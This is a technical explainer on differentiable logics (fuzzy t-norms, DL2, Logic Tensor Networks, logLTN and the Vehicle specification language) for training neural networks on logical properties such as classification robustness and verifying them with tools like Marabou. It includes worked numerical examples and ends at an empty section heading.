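# Differentiable fuzzy logics: training neural networks on logical properties and checking whether the properties hold

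## Turning a logical property into a training signal

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating a logical formula into a real-valued function with usable gradients. Engineers can use it to train a neural network to satisfy a logical property as well as fit its data. They write the property as a formula, translate the formula into a function, and use the ordinary training procedure to improve the function's value. Fuzzy logics, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, are one family of differentiable logics. Machine-learning researchers and control engineers have designed others.

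Training on data alone often fails to produce the wanted behaviour. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels imperceptibly. They add that a network cannot learn to resist such changes from its dataset, because the requirement covers images outside the dataset. One response is a loop that Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, call continuous verification. Engineers train the network with the property built into the objective, use a separate program to try to prove that the property holds, and retrain if the proof fails.

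### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function f_θ that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another list, such as one score per class. The weights θ are the adjustable numbers in the function. A loss measures how far the output is from the desired one. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.69 at 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Many networks compute raw scores, called logits, and then convert them into probabilities.

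The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the slope for a weight is zero, that weight does not change, however bad the network's output is.

### Two properties, and why a verdict is not enough

Classification robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one image. Let x̂ be an image whose true class is c, and let ε be a small number. The property reads:

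for every x with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every class i, f_θ(x)_c ≥ f_θ(x)_i.

The distance ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed region is a cube centred on x̂. For a 28 × 28 grey-scale image with ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), independently of the others. The true class must score at least as high as every other class at every point of the cube.

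*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares related requirements that researchers also call robustness. Standard robustness limits how far the output may move, and a network can satisfy it while giving the same wrong answer everywhere. Strong classification robustness requires the true class to score above a fixed threshold. If the scores are probabilities and the threshold exceeds 0.5, this implies classification robustness, since no other class can reach 0.5. The implication fails for logits, because the true class can score 0.7 while another class scores 3. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit version and notes that it does not prevent the label from changing.

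The other example is the rule that anything the network recognises as a pedestrian must also be recognised as a person, written as "for all x, pedestrian(x) → person(x)". Here x ranges over objects in images, and the network outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each predicate. The rule can correct the network on unlabelled images, because a high score for "pedestrian" with a low score for "person" is wrong whatever the object is. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) study rules of this form, such as "all ravens are black", in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*.

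Gradient descent cannot train a network on a plain verdict of 1 for true and 0 for false, because the verdict's slope with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the verdict jumps. Suppose that for some image the true class scores 2.0 and a rival scores 2.3, so robustness fails. If a slight change of weights raises the 2.0 to 2.01, robustness still fails and the verdict stays at 0, changing only when the scores cross. But the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.3 to 0.29, and its slope shows which weights to change.

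How one writes the property therefore matters. Casadio and colleagues wrote classification robustness as "the highest-scoring class is c". Picking out the highest-scoring class is not differentiable, and they concluded that DL2, an early differentiable logic, could not express the property. Flinkow and colleagues write it as a conjunction of comparisons, one for each class, each of which has a usable translation, including in DL2. Verification researchers also compare scores this way. The analysis in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) appends to the network a layer that computes the difference between the reference class's score and each other score.

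### Truth degrees and the fuzzy connectives

Fuzzy logic replaces the true-or-false value of a statement with a truth degree, a number in [0,1] where 0 is fully false and 1 is fully true. The degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, so every connective is a function on that interval. These logics are much older than their use in training. Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a three-valued logic early in the twentieth century, and in 1930 he and Alfred Tarski published a version with infinitely many values. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces the mathematical discipline to Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph.

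A t-norm represents "and" as a function T on pairs of truth degrees. T is commutative, associative and monotone (raising either input never lowers the output), and 1 is its neutral element, so T(1, a) = a. These conditions make T agree with classical "and" when both inputs are 0 or 1, but T can vary widely for other inputs. The dual "or" follows from T by De Morgan's law, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The table evaluates three common choices of T at a = 0.8 and b = 0.6.

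| Logic | "and" | Value | Dual "or" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.4 | min(1, a + b) | 1 |
| Product | ab | 0.48 | a + b − ab | 0.92 |

If two statements are true to degrees 0.8 and 0.6, the Gödel conjunction takes the smaller degree, 0.6. The Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up how far each degree falls short of 1, here 0.2 and 0.4, and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.4. The product conjunction multiplies the degrees like probabilities of independent events, which gives 0.48.

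Van Krieken and colleagues use 1 − a as the negation of a truth degree a with every t-norm. Flinkow and colleagues list a stricter negation for the Gödel and product logics, which equals 1 when a is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. With this negation, a "person" degree of 0.01 makes "not a person" completely false.

A fuzzy implication I(a, c) never decreases as the consequent c increases and never increases as the antecedent a increases. One way to define it follows the classical reading "not a, or c". The other, the residual implication, is the largest b for which T(a, b) ≤ c, so it equals 1 whenever the consequent is at least as true as the antecedent. If a figure is a pedestrian to degree 0.8 and a person to degree 0.6, the residual implication "pedestrian implies person" has a value of 0.6 in Gödel logic, 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.75 in product logic. The "not a, or c" versions give 0.6,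 0.8 and 0.68.

The constructions differ more on a doubtful figure with pedestrian degree 0.3 and person degree 0.4. All three residual implications give 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied. The "not a, or c" versions give 0.7 (Gödel), 1 (Łukasiewicz) and 0.82 (product), so training would try to correct this output only if the engineer had chosen the Gödel or product version.

An aggregator represents "for all" or "there exists" by combining many truth degrees into one. The simplest "for all" applies the t-norm repeatedly across the objects. If a hundred objects each satisfy the pedestrian rule to degree 0.99, the Gödel aggregate is 0.99, the product aggregate is about 0.37 and the Łukasiewicz aggregate is 0. An average, which does not come directly from a t-norm, gives 0.99. When there are too many objects to evaluate, training uses a sample. Van Krieken and colleagues warn that sampling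 loses soundness, because different samples give the same formula different truth degrees.

They also work through an example in which a network is given a picture of two objects. It rates the larger as a chair to degree 0.9 and the smaller as part of it to degree 0.95, but rates the smaller only 0.5 as a cushion and 0.1 as an armrest. The background rule states that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With product operators and the "not a, or c" implication, the rule is true to degree 0.612. Its slope is steepest with respect to the cushion rating, at about 0.77, so raising that rating increases the rule's truth fastest. The chain rule then gives the corresponding changes to the network's weights. Other operators would give different slopes, which are sometimes zero.

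### Three scales

Not every differentiable logic uses [0,1]. The conventions differ in range and in direction:

| Logic | Range | What counts as true |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logics | [0, 1] | 1 is fully true |
| DL2 | [0, ∞] | 0 is true; larger values are worse violations |
| The logic based on Signal Temporal Logic | the whole real line | positive values |
| Quantitative linear logic | the whole real line | zero and negative values |

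Signal Temporal Logic is a language for requirements on signals that change over time. Quantitative linear logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues proposed in 2026, records the margin by which a comparison holds, whereas DL2 gives 0 however large the margin. For the property that a rival class scores no more than the true class, both logics give 0.3 when the true class scores 2.0 and the rival scores 2.3. If the scores are swapped, the property holds, and DL2 gives 0 while QLL gives −0.3.

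Fuzzy logics need a further step here, because a difference between two scores is not a truth degree. Slusarz and colleagues assume an "oracle" that maps each basic comparison into [0,1]. In practice, practitioners have to choose that map, and their choice affects both the value and slope of the result.

Training minimises the objective, so if higher values mean truer in a logic, the truth degree must be reversed before it enters the objective. Van Krieken and colleagues negate the truth degree; subtracting it from one gives the same slopes. The logical loss is the value after this reversal, if needed, so lower is always better.

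### The combined objective

A network that obeys a rule may still be useless. A detector that gives every object a pedestrian degree of 0 satisfies the pedestrian rule perfectly. Training therefore combines the logical loss with the ordinary prediction loss. For a property that must hold throughout a region around each example, Flinkow and colleagues write the objective in this form:

minimise over θ the average, across examples (x̂, c), of
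L_pred(f_θ(x̂), c) + λ · max { L_φ(f_θ(x), c) : x in B_ε(x̂) }.

L_pred is the prediction loss, L_φ is the logical loss of the property φ, and B_ε(x̂) is the cube around the example. The weight λ sets how much the property counts relative to accuracy. For the pedestrian rule, an aggregator over the given objects replaces the inner maximum.

The maximum is a strict reading of "for all" because it is small only if the logical loss is small at every point of the region. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for any property of the form "for all x, P(x) implies S(x)". The condition P defines the region, and the search is for the input in that region with the highest loss for S.

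The same value of λ has different effects in different logics, because their losses and gradients differ in size. To compare logics fairly, Flinkow and colleagues recompute λ during training as half the length of the prediction gradient divided by the length of the logical gradient. If the prediction gradient has length 2 and the logical gradient has length 8, λ is 0.125, and the weighted logical gradient has length 1, half that of the prediction gradient. They use the factor of one half for every logic without tuning it for each.

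### Projected gradient descent: searching for the worst input

Nobody can evaluate the logical loss at every point of a 784-dimensional cube, and random sampling is a poor substitute. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random points around their images, 100% of the samples met standard robustness and more than 98% met strong classification robustness. They judged these figures deceptively high, because random points in so many dimensions miss the violations that are hard to find.

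Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses slopes to search instead. During this search the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of a training method with the step

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L) ).

The gradient ∇_x L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. Each step moves every pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls any pixel that has left the allowed region back into it. For example, if ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and the direction stays upward, a pixel that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. The search repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several random starting points. Training then computes the weight gradient at the worst input found and uses it to update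 the network.

Mądry and colleagues applied the method to the prediction loss. Property-guided training applies it to the logical loss instead, to search for violations of whatever property the engineer wrote down.

The search may not reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from two standard datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that restarting the same search would add little, though they concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Flinkow and colleagues use a later variant, AutoPGD, because the plain version's success depends heavily on its settings. Both versions can only underestimate the worst loss in the region, so a low logical loss during training is an optimistic estimate of the worst case.

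### What a verifier does instead

The same search, called an attack when used after training, can test whether the property holds. If it finds an input that violates the property, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it finds no such input, the property could still be false.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds. In Cordeiro and colleagues' formulation, it receives a network f, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs. It must either prove that f(x) satisfies Q for every x satisfying P, or produce a counterexample. For classification robustness, P restricts x to the cube and Q requires the true class to score highest.

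A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it reasons about regions. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which ReLU units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether a violation exists in that part of the cube. But a network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2^100 activity patterns. Verifiers rule out most of them in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so Flinkow and colleagues chose small networks for their experiments. They also gave the verifier 30 seconds per query and counted unresolved cases as "unknown".

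Constraint security is the share of test inputs around which an attack finds no violation. Verified satisfaction is the share around which a verifier proves that no violation exists. If the verifier is correct, constraint security is at least as high as verified satisfaction on the same inputs.

A proof that a network satisfies a property applies to a mathematical model of the network. Most verifiers use exact real arithmetic in this model, but a deployed network rounds its results at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues report that proofs about the exact model do not necessarily hold for the rounded program, and that other researchers have found inputs on which a network with such a proof violates the property when run in floating-point arithmetic.

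## How Logic Tensor Networks, DL2 and Vehicle translate a specification

Logic Tensor Networks, DL2 and Vehicle all turn a formula into a loss, but they were designed for different kinds of formula. Logic Tensor Networks came out of work on knowledge about objects and their relations, so they suit the pedestrian rule well. DL2 handles numerical constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, such as robustness. Vehicle is a language in which engineers write a property once and use the same text to train a network, verify it and prove properties of the larger system around it.

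### Logic Tensor Networks

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, defined a language called Real Logic. It has the syntax of first-order logic, with functions, predicates, connectives, quantifiers and constants that name objects. A "grounding" gives every symbol a numerical meaning. A constant becomes a vector of features, a function symbol becomes a function from vectors to vectors, and a predicate becomes a function from vectors to truth degrees. In the 2016 version, each predicate was a small neural network ending in a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

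The features can be learned instead of measured. In the main example, the knowledge base contains no features. It lists who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom among 14 people, and adds general rules, such as that smoking spreads among friends. Training chooses up to 30 numbers as each person's features, along with the weights of the predicates, to make the facts and rules as true as possible. Two of the smokers do not have cancer, which contradicts the rule that smoking causes it, and training ends with a grounding in which that rule is only partly true.

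This version replaces "there exists" with a function. "Everyone has a friend" becomes friend(x, g(x)), where g is a new function learned during training. Given one person's features, g returns the features of a typical friend, who need not be anyone on the list. Each formula also has an interval of acceptable truth degrees, and its loss is the distance between its actual degree and that interval. If the interval is 0.9 to 1 and the formula's degree is 0.7, the loss is 0.2.

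*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) gave the system the form that most later work uses. A variable now stands for a finite list of objects, usually a batch of data. A formula with free variables becomes a table of truth degrees with one axis for each variable. With four objects, "pedestrian(x)" gives four numbers and "near(x, y)" gives sixteen. Connectives work on the table entry by entry, and a quantifier removes an axis by combining the values along it into one number. "For all x" therefore means "for all the objects in the batch", and the formula does not constrain any object outside the batch.

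The default connectives are the product ones, with the "not a, or c" implication, which works out as 1 − a + ac. Badreddine and colleagues call this configuration product real logic. For the quantifiers they use generalised means with an exponent p of at least 1:

for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − a_i)^p )^(1/p)

there exists: ( (1/n) Σ a_i^p )^(1/p)

The "for all" formula measures how far each degree a_i falls short of 1, averages the p-th powers of these shortfalls, takes the p-th root and subtracts the result from 1. With p = 1, both quantifiers equal the ordinary average of the degrees. As p grows, "for all" approaches the smallest degree and "there exists" approaches the largest.

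Here is the pedestrian rule, "for all x, pedestrian(x) → person(x)", on a batch of four objects.

| Object | Pedestrian | Person | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.955 |

For object B the calculation is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The quantified rule has a truth degree of 0.853 with p = 1, 0.814 with p = 2 and 0.745 with p = 6, while taking the minimum over the objects would give 0.68. A higher exponent gives more weight to objects that satisfy the rule poorly. Badreddine and colleagues allow a different exponent for each formula, so a rule with known exceptions can have a low one.

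Labelled data can also enter as formulas. If x runs over images and y over their labels, the statement "image x has label y" should hold only for matching pairs, so a "diagonal" quantifier restricts it to those pairs. A further aggregator combines all the formulas in the knowledge base into one degree of satisfaction, and the loss is 1 minus that degree. Suppose the knowledge base contains the pedestrian rule, at 0.814, and the labelled examples, at 0.9. With the "for all" formula and p = 2 as the aggregator, overall satisfaction is 0.850 and the loss is 0.150. Because the prediction loss is one more formula, there is no separate weight λ to set, although the exponents and the choice of aggregator also affect the balance between formulas.

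An engineer can also restrict a quantifier with a guard, a true-or-false condition that selects objects before the aggregation. The guarded rule "for all x with pedestrian(x) > 0.5, person(x)" keeps only objects A and B, and its truth degree at p = 2 is 0.715. A guard and an implication with the same condition are equivalent in classical logic, but here they differ in truth degree and in which scores training can change. No gradient passes through the guard, so training on the guarded rule can only raise the person scores of A and B, while training on the implication can also lower the pedestrian score of B. If no object passes the guard, "for all" returns 1.

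Some of these operators have zero or unbounded slopes at the ends of the interval, so Badreddine and colleagues shift their inputs slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying them. The shifted operators depart slightly from fuzzy logic. With a shift of 0.0001, the conjunction of 0.5 and 1 is 0.50005, whereas a t-norm must return exactly 0.5. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) still defines its quantifiers with the same two generalised-mean formulas, and its objects include loan applications.

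### Working in logarithms: logLTN

A product of many truth degrees soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, so programs that use the product for "for all" usually add the degrees' logarithms instead. Van Krieken and colleagues did this in their version of product real logic. But a "for all" that returns a logarithm cannot be an input to a connective that takes numbers between 0 and 1, so a formula such as "(for all u, P(u)) or (for all v, Q(v))" has no translation.

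Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, keep every value in logarithms from the predicates to the loss. Full truth becomes 0 and full falsity becomes minus infinity. "And" becomes a sum of logarithms and "for all" becomes their mean. "Or" and "there exists" become an operation called LogMeanExp, a smooth maximum with a parameter α:

(1/α) log( (1/n) Σ e^(α log a_i) )

Since e^(α log a) is a^α, this is the logarithm of the earlier "there exists" formula with p = α. So "there exists" keeps its old meaning, while "or" and "for all" change.

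The more familiar smooth maximum, LogSumExp, omits the division by n. Badreddine and colleagues reject it because it can exceed 0, the top of the log scale. For two fully true statements and α = 1, it gives log 2, about 0.69, which corresponds to a truth degree of 2, while LogMeanExp correctly gives 0.

They take the mean in "for all" for a different reason, to give each formula the same weight whatever the batch size. If "for all" added up the logarithms for 100 objects, its gradient would have a total weight of 100, while the gradient of a "there exists" formula always has a total weight of 1. Training would then favor the universal formula over the existential one. Taking the mean also changes the objective, since it makes "for all" a geometric mean instead of a product.

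Negation requires log(1 − a), which is awkward to compute when the program holds only log a. Badreddine and colleagues therefore rewrite each formula so that "not" applies only to single predicates. For a predicate that ends in a sigmoid, they use the identity log(1 − σ(u)) = log σ(u) − u. If u = 100, σ(u) rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the direct calculation takes the logarithm of 0. The identity gives −100, which is correct to many digits.

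In this system the pedestrian rule becomes "for all x, not pedestrian(x) or person(x)". When α is large, the "or" is close to a maximum, and the four objects in the table get truth degrees of about 0.95, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. The mean of their logarithms is −0.243, so the loss is 0.243 and the rule's truth degree is 0.785.

Moving the negations inward can change a formula's degree of truth, because the product and the maximum do not obey De Morgan's laws together. If P and Q are both true to degree 0.5, "not (P and Q)" has degree 0.75 but "not P or not Q" has only 0.5. Badreddine and colleagues prove that the rewritten formula is never truer than the original, so the original is always satisfied at least as well as the rewritten one. Their proof covers the plain product and maximum, and the result can fail once the mean replaces the sum. For two objects with degrees 1 and 0.1, "not for all"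 has degree 0.68, while the rewritten "there exists one that is not" has degree 0.9 under the maximum.

### DL2: losses built from comparisons

The basic formulas of *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) compare two numbers. Each number can be given by almost any expression with a usable gradient, including an input, an output or the activation of a unit inside the network. DL2 translates formulas using these numbers directly, without truth degrees.

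| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | a constant ξ > 0 if the two are equal, otherwise 0 |
| t = t′ | loss of t ≤ t′ plus loss of t′ ≤ t |
| t < t′ | loss of t ≤ t′ plus loss of t ≠ t′ |
| A and B | loss of A plus loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A times loss of B |

Because 0 represents "true", "and" becomes a sum and "or" becomes a product. A sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0, and a product is 0 if any of them is. The loss is therefore 0 exactly when the formula holds, by induction on the formula.

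DL2 has no numerical rule for negation, so it uses logical equivalences to push each negation inward until it reaches a comparison, then replaces the comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t". DL2 rewrites an implication "if A then B" as "not A or B" and then applies the same steps.

For classification robustness at a single point, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each rival class. If the true class scores 2.0 and the rivals score 2.3 and 2.1, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Raising the true class's score to 2.2 lowers the loss to 0.1, and at 2.3 or above the loss is 0.

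Fischer and colleagues wrote a constraint containing a disjunction for a dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups. The total probability p of each group, such as "people", must be either very small or very large (p < ε or p > 1 − ε). The network has no output for "people", so the formula adds up the outputs for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. With ε = 0.05 and a total of 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3), or about 0.16. The loss is 0 if the total is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

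The pedestrian rule has to be written as a comparison, such as "pedestrian(x) ≤ person(x)", before DL2 can use it. Object B, with degrees 0.8 and 0.6, then has a loss of 0.2, and the other three objects have none. The residual implications of fuzzy logic also don't penalize object C.

#### Searching for counterexamples

When a property must hold throughout a region, Fischer and colleagues describe training as a game between an adversary, which searches for an input z that violates the property, and an optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights. The adversary minimises the loss of the negated property rather than maximising the loss of the property itself.

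Negating the property helps the adversary at points where robustness still holds. Suppose the true class scores 2.0 and the rivals score 1.7 and 1.5. The loss of the property is 0 and stays 0 when the input moves slightly, so its slope gives the adversary no direction. The negated property is "the first rival beats the true class, or the second one does". Its loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and following its slope downwards leads towards inputs where one of the rivals catches up.

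If the region is written into the formula, as in "if z is within ε of x, then ...", the adversary has to minimise a sum of two terms, one for staying in the region and one for breaking the property. These terms can differ greatly in size, and gradient descent tends to mainly reduce the larger one. DL2 therefore removes conditions that describe simple convex sets, such as cubes, balls and line segments, from the formula and enforces them in the projection step of projected gradient descent.

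Fischer and colleagues report that each pass through the data takes roughly ten times as long with this search and about twice as long with constraints that concern only the training examples.

#### Querying a trained network

DL2 can use the same translation to answer questions about a network whose weights are fixed. Its query language resembles the database language SQL. A "find" clause names the unknown inputs and their dimensions, and a "where" clause states the constraints. An optional "init" clause gives starting values, and an optional "return" clause specifies what to compute from the result.

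One DL2 query searches for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, that the network classifies as a truck. The image's largest difference from a given picture of a deer, in any single pixel value, must be more than 5 and less than 25. Other queries search for an image that two networks classify differently, or for one that the network classifies as a deer while a chosen internal unit is inactive.

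DL2 turns the "where" clause into a loss and minimises it until it reaches 0 or time runs out. The limits on pixel values alone require 6,144 comparisons, two for each of 3,072 numbers. DL2 passes these to the optimiser as bounds, which leaves 11 terms in the loss, nine for "truck scores above every other class" and two for the distance from the deer. As with any attack, failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

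### Vehicle: one text for training and verification

DL2 only produces a loss, so verification requires other tools. A team that wants to train a controller, verify it and prove that the whole machine is safe normally writes the property three times, in three formats, and trusts that the versions agree. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) add in *Vehicle* that the versions may use different quantities. An engineer thinks in metres, while the network receives rescaled numbers without units. This makes it hard to join proofs about the network to proofs about the rest of the program, a difficulty they call the embedding gap.

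Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting crosswind. A sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. At each step the controller, a small neural network, takes the current and the previous reading and returns a change in sideways velocity. In paraphrase, the specification reads:

```
network    controller takes two real numbers and returns one
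define     safeInput(x):   -3.25 ≤ current ≤ 3.25  and
                           -3.25 ≤ previous ≤ 3.25
define     safeOutput(x):  -1.25 < controller(rescaled x)
                                   + 2 × current − previous < 1.25
property   safe:           for all x, safeInput(x) implies safeOutput(x)
```

The rescaling adds 4 to each reading and divides the sum by 8. Vehicle uses a typed functional language. The types record the dimensions of each array, so the compiler catches a reference to a third sensor reading or a network of the wrong shape. The specification gives only the network's type. The user supplies the file containing the trained network when compiling, along with any datasets or parameters that the specification declares.

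#### Compiling to a loss

To build the loss, the compiler separates the conditions on the quantified variable from the conditions on the network's behaviour. In the car example, safeInput becomes the domain from which training draws values of x. The differentiable logic interprets only safeOutput, which is two comparisons joined by "and", and leaves the arithmetic inside them unchanged. This split removes the implication, so the choice of fuzzy implication makes no difference to this property. The choice would matter for the pedestrian rule, because both sides of that implication are outputs of the network.

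The user picks the logic by name. Daggitt and colleagues had implemented DL2 and the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager fuzzy logics. If the current reading is 1.0, the previous one is 0.5 and the controller returns −0.1, the middle expression is −0.1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.4. This exceeds the upper limit of 1.25, so the DL2 loss is 0.15. Any output between −2.75 and −0.25 would reduce the loss to 0.

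#### Compiling to verifier queries

For verification, the Vehicle compiler negates the property and translates the negation into queries for Marabou, a verifier that looks for an input satisfying a list of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The controller can violate the property by exceeding the upper limit or falling below the lower one, so there are two queries. The property holds if neither has a solution.

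The queries use the network's rescaled inputs, so a reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 and a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If u₀ and u₁ are the rescaled readings and y is the output, the condition for exceeding the upper limit becomes y + 16u₀ − 8u₁ ≥ 5.25. Vehicle derives this condition by eliminating the variables in metres, and it converts any counterexample back into metres for the user.

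Vehicle cannot verify more than Marabou can. The constraints must be linear, and the specification must not alternate "for all" with "there exists". The compiler rejects other specifications and reports which part caused the problem. This helps because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

The cycle of training, verifying and retraining, which Slusarz and colleagues call continuous verification, can then use a single specification. Vehicle stores the verification results with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes whenever the file does, so a proof about an earlier version of the network can't be mistaken for a proof about the current one. The cycle is not guaranteed to end. Daggitt and colleagues state that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the property.

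The cycle also depends on the compiler giving the loss and the query the same meaning. Otherwise, training would optimize for a different property from the one the verifier checks. Daggitt and colleagues report machine-checked proofs that both translations are sound and that their results are logically equivalent "in some general sense".

### From the network to the whole system

The car's designers want the car to stay on the road, but the network's specification does not mention the road. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety proof into two parts. Let N be the network, ψ its specification, and Φ the safety property of the whole system. Marabou proves ψ(N). A person using an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof,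 shows that for every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then the system with f as its controller satisfies Φ. Together, these results imply that the system with N as its controller satisfies Φ. The second proof does not depend on the network's internals, so it still applies after retraining as long as the new network also satisfies ψ.

In the car example this argument is short, and it explains the odd constants in the specification. At each step the new position is the old one plus the velocity plus the wind speed. Write p₀ and p₁ for the last two positions, s₀ and s₁ for the sensor readings of them, and c for the controller's response to those readings. The next position works out as 2p₁ − p₀ + c plus the latest shift in the wind. Replacing positions by readings gives

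next position = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2 × (error in s₁) + (error in s₀) + wind shift.

The specification keeps the absolute value of the bracket below 1.25. The errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind shifts by at most 1, so the total is less than 3, half the width of the road. If the car is within 3 metres of the centre, its next reading is within 3.25, so the specification applies again at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. According to Daggitt and colleagues, automatic tools that analyse a network and its environment together can usually cover only a limited period.

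The 2025 version of Vehicle exported specifications only to the prover Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Each of the four provers required between 720 and 981 lines of compiler code, and the team proved the car safe in all of them. They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, using differential equations instead of separate time steps. They believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose prover.

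Provers such as Agda distinguish a Boolean, which a program can compute, from a proposition, which needs a proof. The condition of an "if" must be a Boolean, but a statement about all inputs to the network must be a proposition, because the prover does not contain the network and cannot compute the answer. Vehicle gives its users only one type for both, so its type-checker has to work out from context which is meant before the compiler can export the specification. If a function is used both ways, the compiler exports two copies of it.

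This arrangement requires users to trust software outside the prover. The exported file asserts without proof that the network satisfies its specification. In Agda and Rocq, a call back to Vehicle checks that the stored result matches the network file, but the Isabelle/HOL and Imandra exports lack this check. Daggitt and colleagues accept having to trust more software because provers cannot handle realistic networks themselves. They hope that certificates, which a prover could check step by step, will eventually replace the assertion.

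### What each system can express

| | Logic Tensor Networks | DL2 | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For all" | Mean over a finite list of objects | Search over a convex region, or a sum over examples | Region for training; every point of it for verification |
| "There exists" | Generalised mean over the list | In queries, as a search | In the language, but not alternating with "for all" in verification |
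| Negation | 1 − a; in logLTN, on predicates only | Pushed down to comparisons | Depends on the logic in training; exact in verification |
| Comparison of two numbers | Through a predicate that returns a truth degree | Directly | Directly, but fuzzy logics need a map into [0,1] |
| Several inputs at once | All combinations, or matching pairs | Several searched inputs | Several inputs, with linear constraints in verification |

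The three systems differ most in how they handle "for all". Robustness must hold at every point of a cube, and Logic Tensor Networks can approximate that only if someone supplies points from the cube as data. DL2 searches for the worst point but may miss it. Only Vehicle connects the quantifier to a verifier, Marabou, that can check whether a property holds at every point, and only for properties that Marabou can handle.

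Of the three systems, Logic Tensor Networks handle nested quantifiers most easily. "Every person has an Italian friend" is a single formula, evaluated by aggregating over one axis of a table and then the other. DL2's constraint language can express a "there exists" inside a "for all" only as a written-out finite disjunction. An engineer could state the property in Vehicle and train on it, but the compiler would not translate it into Marabou queries.

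DL2 and Vehicle accept a comparison such as "the true class scores at least as high as the rival" as written. In Real Logic, an engineer has to define a predicate for it, such as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. This predicate gives a tie a truth degree of 0.5, and the degree stays below 1 even when the true class scores much higher. A guard can contain a plain comparison, but the comparison passes no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it about the scores being compared.

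Some properties relate two inputs. The Lipschitz condition, for example, says that the distance between two outputs must stay below a constant L times the distance between the inputs. Fischer and colleagues trained networks on a version in which both inputs range over cubes around training images, so the adversary moves two images at once. If the outputs are 3.0 apart, the inputs are 2.0 apart and L is 1, the loss is 1.0. The condition would not compile for Marabou, because Euclidean distance is not linear. In Logic Tensor Networks, an engineer can state it for pairs of given images. A batch of 100 images has 10,000 ordered pairs, but the engineer can use the diagonal quantifier to select only 100 of them.

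All three systems also need a property that somebody can write down. This is easy for the car, because its safe region has a width in metres. Daggitt and colleagues consider Vehicle hard to apply to language and vision, which often lack clear criteria of correctness. The pedestrian rule avoids this problem by constraining how two of the network's outputs relate, without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

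## What each operator does to the gradient
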